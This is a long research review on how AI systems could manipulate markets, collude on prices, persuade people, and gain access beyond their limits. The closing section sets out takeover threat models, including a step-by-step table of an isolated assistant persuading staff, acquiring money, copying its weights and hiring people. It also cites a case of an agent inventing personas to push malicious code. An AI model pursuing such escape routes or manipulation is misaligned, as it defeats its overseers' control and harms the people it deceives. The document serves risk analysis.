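If each share bought raises the price by one cent, a trader who buys 1,000 shares pushes the price from $100 to $110 and pays an average of $105, or $105,000 in total. Selling the shares pushes the price back down to $100. The average sale price is also $105, so the trader breaks even before fees. Splitting the purchase into ten smaller orders doesn't help, since every share still adds one cent.

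Now suppose the trader spreads a false rumour that lifts the price by $5 just before the sale. The price starts at $115 and falls to $105 as the trader sells, for an average of $110. The trader receives $110,000 and gains $5,000, all of it from people who believed the rumour.

### When trades alone fail

Huberman and Stanzl, in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (2004), study when such a scheme can work without a rumour. They call a series of trades a round trip if the purchases and sales cancel out, and they define manipulation as a round trip with a positive expected profit. They prove that no such round trip exists if several conditions hold together:

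- The trader has no better information about the share's value than anyone else.
- Other people's orders are random from the trader's point of view, so they don't respond to what the trader does.
- The lasting effect of an order on the price is proportional to its size, equally strong for purchases and sales, and the same at all times.
- The immediate effect, which determines what the trader pays, is also equally strong in both directions and is at least half the lasting effect.

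The worked example barely meets the last condition, because the purchase raises the price by $10 but the average cost by only $5. If dealers instead charged the final price for the whole order, the trader would buy at $110, sell at $100 and lose $10,000.

Trades alone can be profitable when one of these conditions fails. Suppose each share sold lowers the price by only half a cent. The trader still pays an average of $105 per share but now sells at an average of $107.50, as the price falls from $110 to $105, and gains $2,500. Allen and Gorton (1991), in *Stock Price Manipulation, Market Microstructure and Asymmetric Information*, give a reason why purchases might move prices more than sales. People often sell because they need cash, whereas buyers can usually choose their moment, so a purchase at an unusual time is more likely to come from someone with private information. The trader can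 also profit if the market becomes more liquid before the sale, meaning that it can absorb larger orders with less effect on the price.

Price effects may not have to be proportional to order size to rule out manipulation in real markets. Mastromatteo and Bouchaud (2014) describe a square-root law, which they say researchers observe universally, where an order four times as large moves the price only twice as far. Huberman and Stanzl's result would suggest that such a market invites manipulation, but Mastromatteo and Bouchaud construct a model that reproduces the law and prove that manipulation is impossible in it.

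The condition about other people's orders is the least realistic, because traders watch one another closely. Allen and Gale show that someone with no special information can profit by buying and then selling if other investors think the buyer might know something. Those investors buy too, and the manipulator sells to them at the higher price.

Aggarwal and Wu looked for evidence of this in 142 cases that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought between 1990 and 2001. Prices were higher when the manipulators sold than when they bought, and fell afterwards. But most of the cases involved rumours or wash trades, in which someone trades with themselves to make a share look popular. The cases show that manipulation can be profitable, but they provide little evidence about whether honest-looking trades are enough. They also include only the manipulators the SEC caught.

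AI systems have learned to manipulate simulated markets through their trades. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a study in which researchers told a trading program only to maximize profit. The program learned through trial and error to spoof the market, as long as it could both place and cancel limit orders (orders to trade only at a stated price or better). The permission to cancel is therefore part of the hazard. Removing this permission would prevent the strategy without changing the program's skill, but honest traders also rely on it to withdraw offers when news arrives.

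### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Collusion, like manipulation, moves prices away from their competitive level. A manipulator can act alone and usually profits from somebody's false belief, whereas collusion takes at least two sellers, who keep prices high by not undercutting each other. Their customers may know this is happening.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple pricing programs would learn to collude without being told to. They simulated a market with two firms, each run by a program that could choose among 15 prices. In every period, each program set a price, saw the other's price and received a profit. The programs couldn't send each other messages, so they could communicate only through their prices, each of which carries less than four bits per period.

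Each program kept a table with an estimated long-run value for every price it could charge, given the two prices in the previous period. That makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each period the program updated one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next period)

Here α controls how fast the program learns, and δ sets the weight given to future profit. Suppose the old estimate is 20, the profit is 2 and the best estimate for the next period is also 20. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the new estimate is 0.85 × 20 + 0.15 × (2 + 0.95 × 20) = 20.15. The programs chose prices at random at first, then relied increasingly on their tables.

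Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the share of the possible extra profit that the programs obtained:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A profit gain of 0% means full competition, and 100% means the two firms together earn as much as a monopolist. Across 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, the average gain was between 70% and 90%.

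High prices alone don't prove collusion, because badly trained programs might not have learned that a lower price would be more profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore looked for a system of rewards and punishments. When one program cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and both then gradually returned to the old prices. Programs with no memory of past prices, which couldn't punish price cuts, made only modest extra profits. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, so that the programs gave little weight to future punishment, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%. Much of the remaining 16% could come from the limited choice of prices.

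With middling settings, the programs took about 850,000 periods to settle down, which is more than 2,300 years for a shop that changes its prices once a day, or about 590 days for one that changes them every minute. But prices began to rise much earlier, and faster learning methods exist. The gain from collusion shrinks with more firms, though Calvano and colleagues still found substantial collusion among three or four.

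These programs would harm customers, but they were not misaligned with the firms that would use them, since they did what a profit-seeking owner would want.

### AI speculators and the meaning of collusion

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, ran a similar test in a simulated financial market. Their programs acted as speculators with private information about an asset's value. Competing speculators normally trade aggressively on such information, which quickly moves the price toward the asset's value and ends the chance to profit. The programs learned to trade less aggressively, and so shared higher profits "without agreement, communication, or intent". As a result, the price reflects the asset's value less accurately, and other investors find it harder to trade.

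Dou and colleagues identify two mechanisms. In a price-trigger strategy, the trading programs trade cautiously until a price movement suggests that one of them has started trading aggressively, and then they punish it by competing harder. This happens when there is little random trading to obscure the signal. The second mechanism, over-pruning, occurs under other conditions. It is a learning bias in which a program drops a strategy too readily after poor results. If all the programs give up on aggressive trading, none of them learns that it would have been profitable.

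Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". He argues that collusion requires a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves deny there was one. He is right about the everyday meaning, but economists such as Calvano and colleagues use the word for a pattern of reward and punishment, however it comes about. Price-trigger strategies fit that usage. Over-pruning arguably doesn't, because it looks more like the failure to learn that Calvano and colleagues took care to rule out. Investors lose about as much from a poor price in either case.

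### Language models in simulated markets

Language models learn from their training text that undercutting a rival can start a price war, so they don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds to discover it. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) put five buyers and five sellers, all language-model agents, in a simulated market for 30 rounds. A trade took place whenever a buyer's bid reached a seller's asking price. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could write to each other. They colluded less under regulatory oversight, but sooner and at higher levels when pressured to make more profit.

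Stopping competing agents from writing to one another would not rule out coordination. The pricing programs coordinated through prices alone, and a seller can't do business without setting a price.

Mixing different models might be a better remedy. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of identical, patient agents kept prices 22% above the competitive level when they ran on DeepSeek-R1, and 57% above it on a more recent closed-source model. Introducing differences between the agents weakened the collusion, but differences in model size alone did not, and could even strengthen it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

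Other studies are less encouraging. In the double auctions, mixed groups of sellers were sometimes at least as prone to collude as groups running on one model. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites another experiment, in which firms chose quantities instead of prices and mixing models did not reliably disrupt collusion. The markets differ in so many ways that it is not yet clear when mixing models reduces collusion.

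### Trading with real money

An experimenter can guarantee that somebody takes the other side of every trade in a simulation, but not in a real market. *Prediction Arena* (2026) gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. The models chose their own trades from January to March 2026, and no person could overrule them. The exchange frequently rejected their orders because nobody would trade at the price they wanted. A model from xAI lost 20% of its money over 424 trades, and one from Zhipu AI lost 16% over 361.

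A much larger record comes from a company that runs trading agents for its users. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,505 accounts in which agents traded cryptocurrency with users' own money for 21 days, as well as a second group of agents over the summer. Neither group showed any ability to predict which way prices would move. The company had little reason to publish this unflattering result unless it was true.

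These experiments tested whether models could profit by forecasting. They provide little evidence about manipulation, since a bad forecaster could still spread a profitable rumour. The accounts on Kalshi were also small. In the worked example, $10,000 would buy just under 100 shares and raise the price by about $1. The models have also improved since then, and some of those on Kalshi were already a generation old when the test ended.

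### Surveillance, position limits and rival traders

Market authorities can watch for suspicious trading, cap how much one trader can hold, and rely on other traders to correct false prices. All three checks were designed for human manipulators, but they would also restrict an AI system.

Surveillance works best when a scheme leaves obvious traces, such as false statements. Manipulation by trades is harder to catch because the orders are real and look legal, as *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) points out. A spoofer may place orders at many price levels within milliseconds and hide the telltale ones far from the current price. Collusion without messages is even harder to catch because competition authorities usually look for an explicit agreement, and none exists. Surveillance is also difficult to evaluate. *Market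 manipulation* (2011), a survey of the research, concludes that little is known about how often manipulation happens or how it responds to regulation.

Position limits reduce how much a manipulator can gain. If the trader in the worked example could hold only 200 shares, the rumour would bring in $1,000 instead of $5,000. But five accounts with 200 shares each would restore the $5,000, so the limit has to cover every account an AI system controls. Something outside the system, such as an exchange or a broker, also has to enforce it.

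Rival traders can make manipulation harder only if they know a share's true value. If they know that a share is worth $100, they can profit by selling it at $115, which pushes the price back down. Aggarwal and Wu analyse a market in which rivals instead try to infer what an informed trader knows from prices, volumes and rumours. More rivals then mean more competition for the manipulator's shares, which can raise the manipulator's profit. Consistent with this, manipulators in their data sold at higher prices when trading was more active. Most of the cases came from small markets with weak disclosure rules, where true values are hard to check, so a misaligned system would probably find a little-known company's shares easier to manipulate than a famous one's.

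### Many systems trading alike

Checks on individual traders can miss harm that no individual intends. Suppose 20 AI agents each hold 200 shares, within their individual limits, and all sell when they read the same false headline. One agent's sale would lower the price by $2, but together they lower it by $40, from $100 to $60. None of the agents has manipulated the market under Pirrong's definition, which requires intent, but the other shareholders have suffered much the same loss as they would have from manipulation.

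Ordinary markets function despite many foolish traders because the traders' mistakes tend to cancel out. If 400 traders each misjudge a share's value by about $10, the average of their estimates will typically be off by only about 50 cents (10 ÷ √400) if their errors are independent, but by the full $10 if they all make the same error. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that agents running on the same model may share their errors.

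*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) argues that if many agents read the same news feed and follow nearly identical policies, they could reproduce several known patterns of manipulation, such as inflated trading volume, even though all their orders are real. The paper's test used historical prices and did not model how the agents' trades would change them, so it cannot show how many agents it would take to cause a crash.

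Real agents may also be less uniform than this argument assumes. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded trading situations to several leading models and found that model families differ sharply in how consistently they make the same choice. However, the agents in their second group borrowed about as heavily in volatile markets as in calm ones, with a median position of five times the money behind it in both. A 20% fall in price wipes out a position of that size. Agents that all borrow this much could be forced to sell at the same time even if they bought for different reasons.

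A misaligned system could manipulate a market without trading. It would only need to publish one false headline where other people's trading agents would read it, because those agents already have the accounts, capital and permission to sell.

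## Targeted persuasion

Persuasion changes what a person believes or does through something they read or hear. A false headline that moves a market through trading programs is different, because it can do so without changing anybody's mind. An AI system needs no money or laboratory to persuade people, and often no internet connection, because its operators read its answers.

### Persuasion, manipulation and targeting

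*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) defines persuasion as influence that works through a person's thinking or decision-making and that the person could in principle resist. It distinguishes rational persuasion, which openly uses reasons and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. Deception is manipulation that works by producing a false belief.

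Suppose a system tries to get a homeowner to buy flood insurance. It could show her a map of past floods, which is rational persuasion. If she panics under deadlines, it could exploit that by rushing her with an offer that ends at midnight, which is manipulation. If it made up the deadline, that is also deception. It could also show her an accurate list of local floods but leave out that her house stands on a hill. This is harder to classify, and Jones and Bergen accept that there may be no clear line in such cases.

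Targeting can mean tailoring a message to its recipient, for example by mentioning a flood on a homeowner's street. It can also mean choosing who receives the message, for example by writing only to people who have just moved to the coast.

Persuasion is hazardous only when someone reads what the system writes, but a system whose output nobody reads is hard to make useful. A developer can keep a skilled hacking system on a sealed computer and still learn from it, but if people read its output, it can try to persuade them. The proof-only arrangement, in which the system submits proofs to a checker, is an exception because people see the checker's verdict and never the system's own words.

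### Predicting a response and changing a mind

A system can predict a person's response without contacting them. For example, it might guess from a woman's old letters that she would oppose a new bus lane, but it would have to reach her to change her mind.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used one model to write replies and another to choose among them. They trained the choosing model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the writing model produced at least 12 possible replies, and the person saw only the one predicted to be most persuasive.

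Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared people who had a persuasive conversation with people who did not. For two openly available models, choosing replies this way added 2.3 points to the average effect. The effect of the smaller one, Llama 3.1-8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a version of the much larger GPT-4o. The leading models of the time gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their possible replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

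The predicting model could work without talking to anyone, but only because thousands of people had already talked with an AI system. A system might also practise on simulated people. Jones and Bergen describe using language models as digital focus groups, and cite a study in which models' judgements of what is persuasive agreed fairly well with people's. But a simulated voter contains only what its builders or its training data put there, so a system that practises only on simulations may learn to persuade them rather than real people.

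### What dialogue adds

The 2025 study is the largest of its kind, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. To measure what a conversation adds to a single message, the study had some participants read a 200-word argument by an AI model and others talk with the model, typically for about nine minutes. The conversation was more persuasive than the written argument by 2.9 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) for GPT-4.5.

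A conversation gives a model feedback and time to say more, and the number of factual claims it makes seems to matter a great deal. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned models one of eight persuasion strategies. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

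Many of the claims were false. When the researchers told the more persuasive of two GPT-4o versions to focus on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Falsehood itself did not seem to help, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one that was not. The errors may be a side effect of making so many claims.

A model's size mattered less than how its developer finished training it. The researchers estimate that using ten times as much computing power in the main training would add 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

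### Contests with expert persuaders

If quantity is so important, an AI system has an advantage over a person who has to type. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested this in 18,978 text conversations between 6,923 participants and either AI models or human persuaders. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral subject.

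The human persuaders had strong incentives, including a top prize of £1,000 in most groups. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising company and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

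| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, against the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters for about eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. The AI's lead over the debaters, measured within each experiment, fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. No individual human persuader was reliably better than the AI.

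The AI's lead over the coached debaters shrank to a tie when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' speed and reply length. It normally started replying almost at once and wrote 294 words per reply, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With the limits, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

Slowing the AI restricted its communication but did not remove its knowledge. The AI lost about 4 of its 14 points and remained as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. A developer could use this kind of limit to reduce persuasion, but not to prevent it. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the human persuaders, who could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, although these rules kept them from using AI-written answers.

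### What personal data adds

The best-known evidence for tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 Americans debated a political or social question for about 10 minutes against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The questions varied in how strongly people felt about them. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

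People who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal data had 81% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's view than people who debated a person without such data (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 with personal data 64% of the time (1.81 ÷ 2.81). Without personal data, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher than a person's, which could easily be chance. Human debaters seemed to gain nothing from the data.

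The original article compared GPT-4 with and without personal data and reported that the personalized version was significantly more persuasive. On 3 September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew this claim because of a calculation error. The estimated improvement in the odds is 49%, but the interval runs from a 3% reduction to a 128% increase, so the experiment can't establish whether personal data helped GPT-4.

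The much larger 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of personalization more precisely. It tested several methods, including giving the model a participant's own written explanation of their view and training it on other people's opinions, demographic details and politics. On average, personalization added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), about one-seventh of what dialogue added. No personalization method added more than 1 point.

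Studies of single written messages have had mixed results on whether personalization makes them more persuasive. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more influential across four studies with 1,788 people in total. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalized appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other, and appeals written for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. The evidence is also thin, as only one study reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly used personalization.

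Personal data may add little to a system's persuasiveness in conversation, because the system can already tailor its arguments somewhat to what the person says. Someone who objects to a tax because of its effect on farmers will probably say so, and the system can then talk about farmers without knowing where the person lives. If this is right, a developer who withholds personal data but allows dialogue leaves the system with the more useful of the two for persuasion.

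It is also unclear from these results how much more sensitive information would help. Age and political affiliation are weak clues to what would persuade a particular person. A system that knew about someone's secret debts or sick child might be much more persuasive, but for ethical reasons no one has tested this on strangers. Jones and Bergen point out that a language model can also collect such information by asking questions and storing the answers.

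### Donations and petitions

A misaligned system would usually need people to act, and a changed opinion might not lead to action. In their last experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The persuaders were Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

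Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. Claude's effect was about 3.2 times as large, though an earlier version of the paper put it at nearly three times. This ratio compares the increases, not the total donations. If the control group gave an average of 40 pence, Claude's group would have given about 61 pence, 1.3 times the canvassers' group's 47. The ratio is also imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the 14.7 pence difference between Claude and the canvassers is much more certain.

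*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI models tried to persuade 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, which required a name and an email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

The conditions that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. In the second experiment, concentrating on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. The effect on opinions was mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while the effect on signing was mostly among people who did, who may only have needed a push to act.

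The opinion results therefore don't measure how many people an AI system could recruit. Gaining someone's trust is not enough either. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a chatbot's personality and emotional language affected how much people trusted it but did not consistently affect their donations.

### Repeated meetings

The effects of a single conversation fade. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants from the donation experiment got a new £1 bonus about four and a half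 months later, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

A system that talks to the same person regularly might keep the effect from fading. Suppose each conversation shifts an opinion by 13 points and 40% of the total shift survives for a month. With monthly conversations, the total shift would eventually settle at about 22 points just after each conversation and 9 points just before the next. Later conversations would probably add less, because the person has already heard the arguments and their opinion has less room to shift. Researchers have not tested whether repetition sustains the effect.

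How quickly persuasion fades matters less for some aims than for others. An election campaign needs opinions to last until polling day, but a fraudster needs a victim to stay convinced only until the money is sent.

### Reach and the choice of reader

A system that can contact many people doesn't have to be very persuasive. Suppose one person in 1,000 would agree to do it a risky favour. If it asks 5,000 people at random, there is a 99% chance that at least one agrees. But nearly 5,000 people would refuse, and any of them might report it.

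Good predictions can replace much of this reach. If the system could pick out 100 people who each have a 5% chance of agreeing, it would again have a 99% chance of finding at least one, with only about 95 refusals. It could use the same untailored messages in both cases. Experiments that assign people to a persuader at random can't measure this advantage, because the persuader doesn't choose whom to approach. The small effect of tailoring is therefore weak evidence that targeting in general adds little.

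The number of people a persuader can reach is also limited. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that platforms use identity checks to control who can send messages, and expect these checks to become stricter. Recipients also have to keep reading. Participants in the study typically spent 14 minutes on a conversation, but they were paid, and few people would give a stranger that much attention.

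### Whether superhuman persuasion requires general ability

Some people in the AI industry once suggested using a very persuasive AI system to convince politicians to ban dangerous AI development. The system would only need to talk, so it might seem safe. In *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such a system could not be narrow. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

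1. People would be wary of a system known for convincing anyone of anything. If one world leader came out of a meeting with it holding completely different views, the next would refuse to go in.
2. To succeed anyway, the system would have to foresee many possible reactions and find the few sequences of words that lead to the result it wants.
3. To foresee people's reactions this well, it would have to be able to think the thoughts that people can think.
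4. Developers train such a system instead of designing its parts, so they can't restrict this ability to predicting people. The system could also use it to see that it would achieve its goals more easily outside its operators' control.

They add that if good arguments are enough to convince politicians, people can present those arguments now. If convincing them would take much more, the skill of doing so is dangerous in itself.

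The experiments are evidence against the broader claim that any persuasion beyond human level requires a detailed model of the listener. AI models beat expert persuaders mainly by making more claims and making them faster, and detailed information about the listener added very little. Llama 3.1-8B, a model that can run on a laptop, became as persuasive as a leading model with the help of a program that predicted a single number. Companies already improve advertisements by showing different versions to different people and keeping whichever gets more clicks, which requires no theory of why people click.

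But all of the persuaders in these experiments were general language models or depended on one. Even the program that predicted a single number was a version of GPT-4o. These models had learned from human writing about people, politics and many other subjects, so the results don't show that a narrow system could do as well.

Yudkowsky and Soares also have a much stronger kind of persuasion in mind. The AI models shifted opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, among people who had no reason to distrust their conversation partner, and most of the shift was gone within months. That is much less than completely changing a wary leader's mind, and the current results don't show what it would take to do that.

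The argument that persuasion takes more than trial and error seems strongest when the target is one particular person. Trial and error works for advertising because a company can try thousands of versions on millions of people. A system would get few attempts at persuading a head of state, and may not get a second if the first is clumsy, so it would have to work out that person's reactions in advance. If it doesn't matter who agrees, the system could approach many people until one does, so a system too narrow to persuade a head of state might still persuade someone more gullible.

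### Distrust and competing messages

There is only weak evidence so far that people resist an AI system's persuasion once they know it is an AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, about three quarters of the people who faced GPT-4 guessed that they were talking to an AI. People who thought they were debating an AI moved more towards their opponent's view, although they may have guessed this because they had been persuaded.

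The worst these participants knew about their partner was that it might be a machine. Yudkowsky and Soares describe distrust of a system known for changing minds, and labeling a system as AI doesn't give it that reputation. A misaligned system could avoid the reputation by hiding how persuasive it is or by pretending to be a person. Impersonating someone the target knows well would be harder. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested only persuaders who were strangers to the participants, and they warn that the AI's lead may not hold against persuaders whom people already know and trust.

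Participants also heard only one side. Jones and Bergen suggest that AI-generated messages for both sides of a dispute might cancel out. This is plausible in an election, where each party can use similar models to reach the same voters. It is less likely when a message is private, because the other side does not know there is anything to answer.

People can't count on noticing false claims. In the contests with experts, participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

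### Costly actions and people with authority

People lose little by signing a petition or giving away part of an unexpected £1. No experiment on this scale has measured persuasion when people had as much to lose as an employee who could be fired for breaking a security rule at a stranger's request, or someone who could go to prison for knowingly helping with a crime.

The closest real case is the AISI test in which an agent invented several people to pressure a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, but one refusal is little evidence of how other people would respond. Unlike participants in the experiments, the maintainer could inspect the code and had a reputation to lose by accepting it.

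People with authority may also be harder to persuade because they know more. In the contests with experts, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Officials also often have advisers and may need a second signature. That signature protects less if the same argument can persuade both signers, which is more likely when they have the same training.

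The people with the most authority over an AI system are often its developers, who may talk with it for hours every day. They may already trust it after months of correct answers, and it doesn't need to pass an identity check or hold a stranger's attention. Jones and Bergen worry that people who treat such systems as colleagues may come to defer to them. Ten-minute conversations with strangers don't test for that deference well.

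## Whether access can be held fixed while ability grows

A persuasive AI system does its damage through conversation, so a developer may hope to keep it safe by choosing whom it talks to. The same hope applies to hacking, trading and laboratory research. It can be set out as an argument:

1. An interaction-dependent hazard nearly disappears when the system has no access to the external world.
2. People can limit a system's access and keep it limited as the system becomes more capable.
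3. So people can keep a very capable system safe, even if its aims are bad.

The first claim is true by definition. The second depends on how AI systems and the people who run them behave. It could fail if a system uses its skills to get more access, or if people give it more access to make it useful.

### Skills that gain access

Carlsmith separates controlling a system's options (what it could do if it tried) from controlling its incentives (what it has reason to do). In his example, Bob is a contractor who wants money for himself. An employer can safely hire him by paying him for his work and denying him access to the company's bank account, while the law gives him a reason not to steal. But if Bob were better at hacking, he might get into the account without anyone knowing. If he were better at avoiding detection, the law would deter him less.

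The employer is therefore relying partly on Bob's lack of skill. Carlsmith concludes that security, monitoring and enforcement have to improve along with the systems they restrain. He adds that people could use other AI systems to help with this.

Some skills do much more than others to help a system get past these limits. Hacking can gain it computers and passwords, persuasion can gain it permissions, and trading can gain it money, whereas getting better at proving theorems doesn't make it easier to open a bank account. Each gain may also make another skill usable. For example, money is no help to a system that can't contact anyone, but once the system has an email account, it can use the money to hire people.

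### A chain of gains

Carlsmith lists things that could help a misaligned system gain power, including secrecy, money, computing power, human labour and automated factories. He does this partly to show that trying to gain power is much easier than succeeding. The table links several of these in a chain, starting with an assistant that answers questions from a company's staff and has no internet connection. The system's weights are the numbers that make up its model.

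| Step | What the system needs at the start | What it gains | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade an employee to connect it to the internet | A reader who can grant access | A connection | The employee refuses, or a second person has to approve |
| Earn money | The connection and an account that can receive payments | Money | Identity checks stop it, or nobody buys what it offers |
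| Run copies of itself on rented computers | Money and a copy of its weights | Independence from its developer | The developer guards the weights, or someone notices a large transfer |
| Hire people | Money and a way to write to them | Physical labour | Workers ask what the job is for, or report it |
| Develop a dangerous technology | Workers, equipment, materials and time | The means to do great harm | Suppliers refuse, experiments take months, or the facilities attract attention |

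The system starts with only what it needs for the first step and gains the rest as it goes. A developer who blocks one step also blocks every later step, unless the system can find another route, such as stealing money instead of earning it or finding volunteers instead of hiring people.

In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a system could get outside help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or asking people. They compare this to crime bosses running their empires from prison. But a crime boss usually enters prison with money, a reputation and loyal followers, whereas the assistant in the table would have to acquire all of these.

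Another example is GPT-4o, a model that many people used through ChatGPT. When OpenAI switched it off, users demanded it back, although it had not been trying to recruit supporters. A system that people already use may therefore get help much more easily than an isolated one.

Success across the whole chain depends strongly on skill. In an invented example, if a system had a 50% chance of success at each of the five steps, it would complete the chain about 3% of the time. A more skilled system with a 90% chance at each step would complete it about 59% of the time. That is nearly 19 times as often, though its chance of success at each step is less than twice as high.

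If the system can keep trying, the risk depends heavily on whether anyone notices its failures. Suppose each step has a 50% chance of success, and each failed attempt at the chain has a 1% chance of leading people to shut the system down for good. The system would eventually succeed about 76% of the time. If the chance of a shutdown were 20%, it would succeed about 14% of the time. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts would not be, since both the system and people could learn from its failures.

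Carlsmith warns against assuming that a system better than humans can do anything physically possible. A system skilled at hacking still has to beat the defences of its time, which may also use AI. Some resources are hard to obtain in secret, and a modern chip factory costs billions of dollars. But future factories and laboratories may need fewer workers, which would remove one of the obstacles in the table.

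The system might also act legally through most of the chain. Carlsmith points out that it could gain power largely by selling useful goods and services. Its early steps would then look like ordinary business, and neither the police nor a bank would have an obvious reason to intervene.

### The dilemma of isolation and usefulness

Yudkowsky and Soares think a system may not need to work for its first connection, because people will provide one. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, another supplement to their book, they recall that sceptics used to expect developers to confine a powerful AI system and let only highly trained gatekeepers talk to it. Yudkowsky and Soares replied that it is easy to stop a system from affecting the world, for example by burying its computers under a dozen metres of concrete, but that this would make the system useless as well as safe. They argued that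 people would give up that safety if they let the system affect the world in order to benefit from it.

They illustrate this with a system that can talk to only one person, Alice, who hopes to get a revolutionary technology from it. If no human could have invented the technology, Alice will almost certainly have to take many steps she does not fully understand, and the system can act on the physical world through her.

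This argument would hold even if nobody could fool Alice into breaking a rule, because following the instructions is her job. Yudkowsky and Soares think a sufficiently clever system could also manipulate her, and mention that Yudkowsky once played the AI in a private chat and talked a human gatekeeper into letting him out. The gatekeeper had only $20 at stake, so the result is weak evidence of how someone guarding a dangerous system would act.

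The argument is strongest when a result is as hard to check as it is to find. If Alice asks for the factors of 3233, she can multiply 53 by 61 herself and doesn't need to trust the system. If she asks for a new medicine, chemists can confirm its structure and doctors can run trials, but they could miss a harmful effect that appears after ten years. If she asks for a machine that works on principles nobody understands, she may have no good way to tell what else it does. The first use is much safer than the last, and it still has some use.

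Even when a middle course is safe and useful, companies may not choose it. Suppose a drug company can let a system suggest molecules for its chemists to test, or let the system run the laboratory. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

| Arrangement | Value to the company | Expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the system's output | 0 | 0 |
| The system suggests molecules | 60 | 2 |
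| The system runs the laboratory | 100 | 50 |

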